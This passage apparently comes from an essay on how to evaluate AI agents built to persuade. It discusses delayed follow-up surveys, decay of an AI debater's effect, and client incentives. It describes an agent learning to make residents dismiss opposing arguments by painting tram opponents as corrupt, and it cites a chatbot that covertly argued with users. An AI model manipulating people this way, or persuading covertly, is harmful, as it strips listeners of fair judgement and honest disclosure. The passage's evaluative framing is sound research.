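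Asking people again after a few months is not a good substitute for a reply, because a low score may mean only that they forgot the conversation. In the study that tested the debaters, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

An agent could also learn to make listeners ignore the reply. If it persuades residents that everyone who opposes the tram is corrupt, they may keep supporting the tram no matter how good the opposing argument is. An evaluator could test for this by having the opponent include an important true fact that the residents don't know, then checking whether the residents accept it.

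Clients may not want this score either. A candidate gains nothing from support that would survive a debate held after the vote. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot has more reason to care. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot had covertly argued with them were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, even though it had barely changed their minds.
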